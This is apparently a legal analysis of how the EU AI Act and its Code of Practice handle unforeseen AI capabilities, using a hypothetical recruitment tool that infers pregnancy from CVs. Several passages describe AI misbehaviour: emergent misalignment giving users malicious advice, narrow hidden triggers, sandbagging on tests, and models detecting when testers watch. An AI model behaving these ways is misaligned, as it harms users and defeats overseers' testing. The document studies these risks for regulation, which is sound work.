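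**Leaving a margin.** Suppose the start-up accepts a gap of up to 2 percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women, but releases the tool only if the measured gap is below 1 point. If the tool shortlists 30% of the men and treats women the same, except that it rejects the 5% whose CVs suggest pregnancy, the gap is 1.5 points. The tool would pass the 2-point limit but fail the 1-point limit, even though nobody had thought of pregnancy. The stricter limit requires more testing. The start-up needs about 67,000 separate CVs from each sex to measure the gap to within half a point, though far fewer if it uses matched pairs.

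The start-up can restrict the tool by withholding free text from the scoring stage and blocking connections to other software that its customers do not need. These limits work against abilities nobody has identified, but they may also remove information that makes the rankings more accurate.

A search has the strongest legal basis, because point (a) requires providers to identify risks, and a provider that does not look for them cannot claim it could not have found them. Article 9(5) supports restrictions because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The case for a margin is weaker because it depends on the broader reading of "overall residual risk".

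Article 9 calls for "targeted" measures, which a provider can take against an unexpected capability if its risk file describes the risk specifically enough. The start-up, for example, can record that the model may infer personal facts from free text and that these may affect the ranking. That description covers pregnancy, illness, religion and facts the start-up has not thought of, and it is precise enough to justify keeping free text out of the scoring stage. Providers could object that nobody can target "something unexpected", which is a fair criticism of a risk file that merely notes that AI can be unpredictable.

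General unpredictability is also not enough to make a system unacceptable under the Act. Rane proposes a presumption against using AI wherever its decisions could significantly harm people. Annex III consists largely of such uses, but the Act permits them if the provider meets its requirements.

### Four cases

Four cases, each a different kind of surprise, test the four readings of "reasonably foreseeable." The first three involve the recruitment tool. The fourth involves emergent misalignment. It is set in 2024, before Betley and colleagues published their discovery, and assumes for the sake of argument that Article 9 already applied.

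| Case | Cost and benefit | Accessible knowledge | Precaution | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on a measured trend, arrival date unknown | Foreseeable, since repeating the test is cheap | Foreseeable from the test results | Foreseeable, since the trend is evidence | Foreseeable |
| Ability unlocked by a known technique | Foreseeable if trying the technique is worth the cost | Foreseeable if the technique was accessible at release | Foreseeable if it has worked on similar models | Foreseeable |
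| Known ability made harmful by a new tool | Depends on how likely customers are to add the tool | Foreseeable if that type of tool already existed | Foreseeable if there is evidence from similar combinations | Foreseeable if the harm is familiar |
| Behaviour no expert predicted | Only if a cheap general check would reveal it | Foreseeable if existing tests would reveal it | Not foreseeable before someone observes it | Foreseeable only if the harm is familiar |

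The start-up can record its own trend for pregnancy detection. Suppose it tests each new version of its supplier's model by showing it pairs of CVs and asking which applicant is pregnant. Guessing would score 50%. The last four versions scored 51%, 54%, 58% and 63%, and the start-up believes that the rankings will become unfair at about 75%. If the gains keep growing by a point each time, the model will pass 75% in two more versions. If it gains 4 points per version, the average so far, it will reach 75% in three. With a new version every six months, that would take a year or eighteen months.

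This risk is foreseeable under all four readings, because a provider has to foresee the risk but not when it will arise. The timing affects when the start-up needs its safeguards, and it is hard to predict. Even AISI misjudged how long its hardest cyber range would last. Waiting eighteen months to review the problem could easily be too late, so the start-up should repeat the test before it adopts each new version and add safeguards when the score reaches a level set in advance, say 65%.

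Suppose the start-up tests its model with short answers and finds no sign that it can detect pregnancy. A customer later changes a setting so that the model reasons at length before it scores each applicant, and the ability appears. Researchers have known for years that longer reasoning can improve a model's performance, so the start-up's negative test result is a poor defence. Testing the longer setting on a few hundred matched CVs would probably have cost very little.

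The difficulty is that there are many known techniques. Under the cost-benefit reading, the start-up could try only the cheap ones and those its customers are likely to use. Under the accessible-knowledge reading, adapted to the Act's wording, it would have to use established methods, but would need to do expensive fine-tuning solely to reveal an ability only if the possible harm was grave. A known technique can also produce an unexpectedly large improvement, as the new scaffold did on CORE-Bench, but trying a second scaffold would still have been a reasonable step.

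**A new tool can make a known ability harmful.** Suppose the supermarket's web-searching agent finds a post about an applicant's pregnancy and adds it to their file. The start-up knew that its model could pick out personal facts from text, which was harmless while the model received only qualifications and experience. The model has gained no new ability, so the start-up has to foresee only what its customer will do.

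This case is the easiest to fit into the Act, because the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. Web-searching agents are already common, and a recruiter has an obvious reason to use one. The answer would be different for a type of tool that did not exist at release. The start-up could not have described that tool in the original risk file, but it could still have anticipated that customers would feed outside information into its own system, and could have made the scoring stage reject that information. Under the kind-of-harm reading, the tool's novelty would matter little, since the result is ordinary discrimination.

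Suppose that in 2024 a company was building a system to mark programming exams. It fine-tuned a model on flawed computer programs, and the model began giving students malicious advice in its written feedback. No provider could reasonably have predicted this, since experts found it highly surprising when Betley and colleagues reported similar behaviour. Under the precautionary reading, the risk was conjecture. Under the kind-of-harm reading, the answer depends on how the harm is described, because unfair marks were a familiar harm of such systems but malicious advice was not.

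The answer is less obvious on the two remaining readings, because a behaviour that nobody could predict may still be easy to discover. If the exam company's model had given misaligned answers as often as Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o did on the larger set of questions (5.9% of the time), asking it 50 such questions would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer (1 − 0.941⁵⁰), and would have cost almost nothing. On the accessible-knowledge reading, the risk was therefore foreseeable, because the company could have discovered the problem with existing methods. It was also foreseeable on the cost-benefit reading if checking a model's general behaviour after fine-tuning was already worth the small cost.

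A company in 2024 had less reason to choose those questions than this calculation suggests, because it might have tested only exam marking. A general check would also have missed some versions of the effect, as it did with Dubiński and colleagues' recipe-trained model until a question mentioned fishing. A provider that searched sensibly but missed such a narrow trigger has the strongest claim that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable. The limit of the duty therefore depends more on what a reasonable search would have found than on what experts had predicted.

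Emergent misalignment has been public since 2025, so a provider whose duties begin in December 2027 cannot call it unforeseeable on any of the four readings. The same applies to other unexpected abilities and behaviours that have already been published. To argue that a risk was unforeseeable, the provider will have to point to an ability or behaviour that is still new then, or to one that appears under conditions it had no good reason to test.

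### Foreseeable risks that Article 9 still leaves out

Article 9 does not cover some risks that everybody can foresee. These differ from unforeseeable risks because a broader reading of "reasonably foreseeable" would not bring them in.

The harm an unexpected capability could cause may have nothing to do with how people use the system. For example, the model inside the recruitment tool may be good at breaking into computers, but if the tool accepts only CVs and returns only scores, nobody can use that ability through it. Hackers may use the same model through another product, but the start-up does not have to manage that risk.

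The duty also doesn't cover harm that doesn't affect health, safety or fundamental rights. If the model unexpectedly ranks long CVs higher and the supermarket ends up with slower shelf-stackers, the supermarket's loss is only commercial. This excludes few serious harms to individuals, since fundamental rights include privacy and non-discrimination. It is harder to argue that the duty covers damage to competition between companies.

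Finally, Article 9(3) excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce. An employer determined to avoid pregnant workers can search by hand for each name on the tool's shortlist. The start-up can foresee this but can do almost nothing about it.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* shows how large these omissions can be. It checks the whole Act against nine malicious uses of AI, meaning uses intended to cause harm:

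| Coverage by the Act | Malicious uses |
|---|---|
| Relatively extensive | State surveillance and oppression |
| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud and scams; cyberattacks |
| None, or only incidental | Biological and chemical weapons; deliberately destructive AI agents; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |

None of these nine is a surprise, and the Elcano Royal Institute counts malicious uses among the most foreseeable routes to catastrophe. Lawmakers deliberately left much of this out of the Act. Scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons were illegal before AI, and the Act excludes military systems because defence is the responsibility of the member states. It also does not regulate people who use AI privately, so someone who defrauds a neighbour with a chatbot may break criminal law but has no duties under the Act. The new prohibition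 in Article 5 has since narrowed one of the gaps listed in the Elcano analysis by covering sexual images of children and of people who did not consent.

According to the analysis, the vagueness of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is also to blame. It reports that OpenAI, in a court case about self-harm, described the use of ChatGPT for that purpose as misuse and "unforeseeable use", among other things. Providers will probably make similar arguments under Article 9. But vagueness explains little of what the table shows, because the provider of a chatbot that is not high-risk has no Article 9 duty to consider misuse, however precisely the Act defines the term.

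Carey (2025) describes the same limit in *Regulating Uncertainty*. A system built on one of the most capable models faces little more than transparency duties unless it has a high-risk use, even though the harm occurs when people use the system. The separate rules for models also have gaps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model that could make it easier to develop biological weapons. Although this danger is foreseeable, the paper concludes that the Act cannot require the model's provider to restrict access, because the model does not seem to qualify as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

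The Elcano Royal Institute suggests that the Commission use its power to amend Annex III, for example to cover persuasive AI. This could work for persuasion, because companies sell products designed to persuade. It would do little about weapons or fraud, because Annex III lists uses that a provider intends, and hardly any provider intends its product for making nerve agents or committing fraud. The few that openly sell AI for crime, such as the makers of the phishing program WormGPT, are unlikely to comply with a requirement to assess risks.

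## Monitoring after release and the duty to update

A provider that could not have foreseen a risk before release may still have to deal with it afterwards. Under the Act, it must monitor how its high-risk system performs in use, correct the system where necessary and report serious harm. A risk the provider discovers this way becomes "known", and Article 9 covers known risks even if nobody could have predicted them.

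### What testing before release can miss

Suppose the start-up tests its recruitment tool on 300 CVs and finds no unfair result. If the tests are independent and representative of real use, a tool with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The start-up can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

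As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that.

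A small sample may also miss the relevant CVs. If half the applicants are women and 1% of the women's CVs contain signs of pregnancy, a random sample of 300 CVs has a 22% chance of including no CV with such signs. If the sample does include one, its rejection will look like any other rejection.

### From a complaint to a known risk

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk and support the provider's monitoring. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so the start-up largely decides what its tool records.

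*Article 72* of the AI Act requires post-market monitoring. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse interactions with other AI systems, such as the supermarket's web-searching agent. The monitoring may be proportionate to the technology and the risks.

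Article 72 does not limit monitoring to risks the provider foresaw. The data must show continuing compliance, including with Article 9, and an unexpected ability can make the remaining risk unacceptable. Monitoring only "performance", which the Act defines as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, is therefore not enough.

Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the start-up finds her CV in its logs. It reruns the tool without the CV's sentence about a planned absence, and this time she makes the shortlist. The start-up repeats the check on 200 similar CVs and usually gets the same result. It now has a risk to evaluate under Article 9(2)(c). This investigation is possible only if the log records the model's version and the text it received, not just its scores.

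Overall statistics might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the start-up's 400 customers process 100,000 CVs from men and 100,000 from women each year, and the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 29.7% of the women. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 0.4 percentage points with this many CVs, so a gap of 0.3 points would not be clear evidence of a problem. A good monitoring plan for this tool would therefore include complaints and regular tests with altered CVs.

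Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system does not comply must immediately bring it into compliance, or withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The discovery does not prove the start-up breached Article 9 before the complaint, because foreseeability depends on what the start-up could have known at the time. But it cannot rely on that defence if it keeps selling the tool unchanged.

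### Reporting serious incidents

Some discoveries also trigger a report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
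- serious harm to property or the environment

A breach of fundamental-rights obligations does not have to be "serious", so a single illegal rejection of a pregnant applicant could be enough. The definition doesn't mention foreseeability either. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

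| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider must generally report sooner if it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The start-up's customers all use the same model, so if they are in several countries, discrimination by the model might count as a widespread infringement, and the start-up would have two days to report it instead of fifteen.

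After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This need not delay an urgent repair for long, since the start-up can notify the authorities and save a copy of the old version on the same day. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

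A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to the deployer. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. A recruitment company may dismiss a single strange rejection, but an authority that receives similar reports from five companies can check whether they all use the same model.

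### What the 2026 regulation changed

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, with a list of what each plan had to include. The European Union's 2026 regulation replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment tools begin. Providers must still have a plan, but they have more freedom to adapt it to their organisation. The drawback is that a binding list could have required every provider to look for unexpected abilities.

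The regulation also changed who receives some incident reports. If the same company or group makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system, the provider reports to the AI Office, which also supervises the models, with exceptions that include regulated products and critical infrastructure. OpenAI would report incidents with its own recruitment tool to the AI Office, while the start-up would report to a national authority. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, so the AI Office can still learn of the start-up's report.

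The wording of Articles 12, 20, 73 and 82 did not change. The postponement covers Articles 12 and 20, but the chapter containing Articles 72, 73 and 82 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. This probably makes no practical difference to the start-up yet, because the rules that classify its tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### When an update requires a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this assessment themselves. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using the system (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*).

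Under Article 3(23), a modification that the first assessment did not anticipate is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Recital 128 sets a lower threshold by including changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks they foresee, but foreseeing a change may let them avoid a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes the provider determined in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. It adds that the exempted changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, so providers can't exempt every future change by declaring it planned.

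#### A model upgrade

CERRE considers a start-up's recruitment tool whose accuracy changes significantly when a newer version replaces the underlying model. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. If the start-up had planned to adopt new versions only if they passed a fixed set of tests, an upgrade that passed would arguably be a planned change.

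But tests written for the old model may miss abilities that only the new one has. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the question is whether a change goes beyond the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An upgrade that lets the model infer much more about applicants from their CVs probably does, so the start-up should treat it as substantial even if the new model passes the old tests. The extra work may be limited, because the Blue Guide does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

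#### A new tool

If the start-up adds web search, applicants' rankings will depend on information that the first assessment did not cover. Unless the start-up had already planned and assessed this change, it is probably substantial. CERRE includes external tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risks.

A supermarket that makes such a change itself takes over the provider's duties, but CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require the supermarket to tell the original provider. The start-up should therefore require customers by contract to report these changes, or it may keep monitoring a product that its customer has rebuilt.

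#### A newly discovered ability

Discovering an ability in an unchanged model is not a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the system. The start-up therefore does not have to repeat the conformity assessment merely because of the discovery, but it still has to reassess the risk and correct the tool if necessary.

The correction is itself a change to the system, however, and if every such change required a new assessment, providers would have a reason to delay repairs. The Blue Guide treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Removing free text from the scoring stage would reduce discrimination but could make the rankings less accurate, so the start-up would have to check the effect on accuracy before treating the repair as maintenance.

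#### Gradual changes and connected systems

Several small updates can together make a substantial change, even if none looks substantial alone. If ten updates each widen the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates by 0.2 percentage points, the gap grows by 2 points. CERRE suggests periodically checking the combined effect of small updates, but notes that this would create more work for providers.

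A change to one system can also make another less reliable. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery and another to warn staff if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The warning program uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update improves the scoring program but shifts its scores, and the warning program may then perform worse although nobody has changed it. It's unclear whether either program has been substantially modified. The duty to monitor interactions is more useful here because it applies even without a substantial modification.

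### Compliant systems that still present a risk

A provider may search properly for risks, monitor carefully and still have a dangerous product. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company responsible to remove that risk. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, and the European Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

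Article 82 therefore applies whether or not the provider could have foreseen the risk. The authority can accept that the start-up could not have predicted the pregnancy inference and still order it to change the tool, without proving fault or waiting for someone to suffer harm.

Foreseeability still plays a small part. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, which covers the initial evaluation, an AI system presents a risk if it meets the definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). That definition covers products that could do more harm to people or public interests than is reasonable for their intended purpose or under normal or "reasonably foreseeable" use. Foreseeability here concerns how people will use the product, not what the model can do. A recruitment tool that discriminates when ranking applicants therefore meets the definition even if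 the cause is surprising, but a tool that causes harm only in some bizarre use might not.

Article 82 allows authorities to restrict a product that meets every legal requirement in order to correct a risk they now know about. A company could object that this is unfair, but the restriction is not a punishment for its earlier conduct, and compliance with the Act does not make the risk acceptable to the people exposed to it.

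Article 82's main weakness is its limited coverage. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover an office assistant whose maker has properly excluded recruitment and other high-risk uses. The exemption for older systems also applies to the whole Act except the banned practices. As worded, it would prevent authorities from using Article 82 against an unchanged recruitment tool that first went on sale in November 2027. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

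### The limits of learning from use

The most obvious objection to relying on monitoring is that people may be harmed before anyone notices a problem. In the example with 200,000 CVs a year, 1,000 women's CVs contain signs of pregnancy, and the tool would have shortlisted 300 of these women if it had treated them fairly. If the start-up takes six months to discover the problem, about 150 women lose their place on a shortlist. By the time the start-up repairs the tool, many of those jobs will have gone to other people.

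Releasing the tool in stages would limit the damage. If only 10 of the 400 similarly sized customers used it for the first six months, about four women would be affected instead of 150. The smaller release would also produce fewer complaints and less data, so the problem might take longer to find. Another option is supervised testing in real-world conditions before release, which the 2026 regulation extended from Annex III systems to many regulated products.

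Deployers also hold much of the evidence. A supermarket knows whom it interviewed and hired, while the start-up that supplied its hiring system may see only the scores. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so it does not entitle the start-up to everything it needs. A supermarket that suspects it has discriminated may hesitate to send its supplier the evidence. Monitoring does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities, although mistakes by police systems can be especially harmful.

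The start-up can reduce this problem through its contracts and instructions. Deployers must monitor the system according to the instructions for use, so the start-up can tell them which results to check and when to report a concern. It can also offer rejected applicants a way to complain directly. Neither measure guarantees good data, and a supplier with thousands of customers will know less about each one than the start-up knows about each of its own.

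A model is harder to correct once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because people can copy the file and run it on their own computers. The Act defines recall to include disabling a system's use. The start-up can do this quickly if its tool runs on its own servers, but a developer cannot disable every copy of a published model. It can issue a warning and a corrected version for companies that build products on the model, but someone who wants the dangerous ability can keep using the old version. The developer's best opportunity to prevent that misuse is before it publishes the weights.

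Rare disasters are the hardest case for monitoring, because a record without incidents is weak evidence that they won't happen. If a system causes a disaster once every 20 years on average, there is a 95% chance that its first year will pass without one. Sharing reports helps, because authorities that oversee 50 similar systems would expect two or three such disasters a year in total. However, if the systems share a model, the same flaw could cause many failures at once, before anyone can learn from the first.

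Near misses can provide warnings before harm occurs. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, refers to an OECD report that defines AI incidents and related terms. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. Article 73 requires reports only of incidents. Article 20 partly fills this gap by requiring a provider that learns its system presents a risk to inform the authorities, even if nobody has been harmed. However, a near miss that the provider considers harmless may still go unreported.

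Monitoring is much better suited to a recruitment tool, whose mistakes are frequent and often correctable, than to a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails. For such a system, the provider has to rely more on restricting, before release, what the system can do.

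## Systemic-risk duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act covers the models most likely to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them against attack. These duties apply however people use the model, unlike those in Article 9, which apply only to systems with high-risk uses.

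### Which models are covered

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition is hard to apply to unexpected abilities, because nobody can compare an ability with the recorded ones until someone has measured it.

Article 51(2) largely avoids this problem by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For language models, a common approximation is:

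C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is how many adjustable numbers the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If N is 100 billion, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, so the provider may have to notify before anyone knows what the model can do.

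The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. If nobody knows enough about the model to show this, the presumption stands, so uncertainty counts against the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers, among other things, the model's test results, autonomy and access to tools, and how many businesses use it.

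Training computation is a crude measure of danger. Better scaffolding or more computation per answer can give a model new abilities without increasing its training computation. If a model below the computation threshold became dangerous in this way, the Commission would have to notice and designate it as posing systemic risk.

These rules would probably not help the recruitment start-up much. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but much weaker models may also be able to infer pregnancy from a CV. The company that makes the start-up's model could reasonably conclude that this inference is not a systemic risk, even if employers across the EU rely on the model.

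### "Possible" risks and "reasonably foreseeable" effects

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers.

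Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It doesn't repeat "reasonably foreseeable", and lawyers can argue either way about whether "possible" widens the duty.

The argument for a wider duty starts with the word "possible". Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks, which include many that fall outside the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks covered by Article 9 of the same Act. Article 55(1)(a) also requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "with a view to identifying" systemic risks. A provider would hardly need such tests if it only had to deal with risks it could already foresee. Recital 110 describes systemic risks that "include, but are not limited to" actual or reasonably foreseeable effects. And Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 9(3), which limits the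 Article 9 duty to risks the provider can do something about.

The argument against the wider reading is that "systemic risk" is a defined term, so its definition applies wherever the term appears. On this reading, a "possible systemic risk" is one that meets the definition, including its foreseeability element, but that the provider has not yet confirmed in its own model. A recital cannot override a definition. The wider reading also sets no point at which a provider can stop searching for risks, which is hard to defend when the Commission can fine it 3% of its worldwide turnover for stopping too soon.

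The two readings often lead to the same result. Suppose a provider suspects that its new model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, but thinks this unlikely. The harm is obvious and only the capability is in doubt, so the provider has to investigate on either reading.

The readings differ for harms nobody has thought of. Suppose millions of people use shopping assistants built on the same model, and the assistants all respond to a false rumour by ordering the same medicine, leaving pharmacies without stock. On the wider reading, the provider should have searched for such dangers before release, while on the narrower one, the duty might begin only when the shortage became an "actual" effect. Even on the narrower reading, the risk might qualify as systemic earlier because of the model's reach, which the definition mentions without requiring that anyone foresee the effects.

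The narrower reading fits the definition better and still gives "possible" a useful meaning. A provider can't ignore a systemic risk just because it is improbable or unconfirmed, and must look for sources of risk, such as an untested ability. A court is much less likely to blame a provider for a harm that no reasonable search would have revealed.

### Forecasts and trigger points

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns Article 55 into ten commitments for the companies that sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta declined. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, but a provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

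A provider that signs must write a Framework describing how it manages systemic risk. For the main risks, the Framework must set tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Under Measure 1.1, the provider must estimate, as far as it can "reasonably foresee", when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

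Article 9 doesn't require such forecasts. Suppose a provider's best model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person 10 hours, and the next tier starts at 40 hours, two doublings away. At AISI's two published doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months, the provider would reach the next tier in 16 or about 9 months. AISI found a steeper trend with larger computing budgets, doubling about every three months, and at that rate the provider would reach it in about 6 months. An honest forecast would give the whole range and some chance of an even earlier date, since two models had already exceeded AISI's earlier trends by spring 2026.

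The provider can use the forecast to plan when its safeguards must be ready, and the AI Office can later compare the forecast with what happened. But the forecast covers only abilities for which the provider has defined tiers, so it will not include a date for an ability that nobody has thought of.

Measure 1.2 depends less on forecasting. The provider must run quick tests throughout the model's life at trigger points, which it can define by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and affordances are what its setup allows it to do, such as using a web browser. The list includes most of the ways capabilities appear late.

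Suppose a training run will use 10²⁶ operations and the provider tests the unfinished model at 10²⁵ operations and at each doubling after that (2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵). An ability that appeared suddenly would go undetected for at most one doubling, if the tests could reveal it. The provider must look more closely if a quick test gives a worrying result, and must fully assess the model before it goes on the market whatever the quick tests show.

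### Identifying risks and imagining scenarios

Measure 2.1 creates two lists. One is fixed and contains four risks that every provider has to assess:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents of this kind
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

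No provider can leave these risks out by arguing that it could not foresee them. For the other list, the provider compiles risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", using five broad categories, including public health and fundamental rights. It must take into account relevant warnings from the AI Office, as well as incidents and near misses involving similar models, so a risk that one company did not expect should also appear on its competitors' lists.

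Samwald and colleagues also name possible sources of risk, including 14 kinds of capability and 10 propensities. The capabilities include planning far ahead, knowing when testers are watching and automating AI research. They do not claim the list is complete, but a provider that goes through it will consider many abilities its own staff might have missed.

Under Measure 2.2, the provider then develops scenarios for how each risk might lead to harm. This goes further than Article 9, which does not specify how detailed a description of a risk must be. Scenarios help testers decide which abilities matter. If an attacker would need the model to find a weakness, write a program to exploit it and avoid detection, the testers can measure all three abilities. But scenarios include only the routes to harm that somebody imagines, so the Code adds a different kind of test.

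### Testing for what nobody expected

Article 9 mentions only tests against metrics the provider has chosen in advance. Measure 3.2 of the Code also requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as guidance on testing models against "a range of foreseeable harms". This description fits the four fixed risks but not open-ended testing, which is meant to find things nobody foresaw. METR (2025) included open-ended testing in a sample framework for companies that follow the Code.

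The Code does not specify how many hours of open-ended testing are enough or what a good session involves. A provider could nominally comply by asking two employees to experiment with the model for an afternoon. Appendix 3.4 makes this harder by requiring qualified testers with adequate time, staff and computation. It also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods.

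Appendix 3.2 addresses the elicitation gap, where tests bring out less of a model's ability than later use does. The provider must test with at least state-of-the-art methods, fine-tuning the model and adapting its scaffold, tools, prompts and computation. It must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly in a test. At a minimum, testers must be as good at bringing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the provider's scenarios, and they must test it with the kinds of tools customers are expected to use.

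This standard is much stricter than Article 9's. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider only the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, whereas Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A provider of recruitment software might therefore be able to ignore an experimental elicitation method that the maker of its model has to try. The difference is reasonable, because model makers are usually larger and closer to the research, and an ability they miss may reach every product built on the model.

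Providers must generally also have independent outsiders test the model. They are exempt if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but they must then count the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on who should qualify.

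### Safety margins, monitoring and precaution

Even good tests will miss some abilities, so Measure 4.1 requires the provider to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The provider must also consider that people may get around its safeguards.

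A practical way to set the margin is to use the provider's past errors. Suppose a risk tier begins at 12-hour hacking tasks, and users eventually got the provider's last few models to complete tasks up to three times as long as its own tests had suggested. The provider should then treat a new model as having reached the tier once it can complete 4-hour tasks in testing. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, and a company with little experience of a risk will have few past errors to learn from. Still, the Code explicitly requires a margin, whereas Article 9 requires one only on a contestable reading of "overall residual risk".

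If a risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. The safeguards that the Code suggests include releasing a model in stages, with no downloadable version at first and wider access only as monitoring data comes in. Staged release helps most when an ability is unexpected, because the provider can still withdraw or correct a model that it runs on its own computers.

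Measure 3.5 requires the provider to gather information on the model's capabilities and propensities after release. The provider must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it exists. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the provider may not sue them for publishing their findings. Evaluators can keep trying new prompts and scaffolds long after the provider's own tests have ended.

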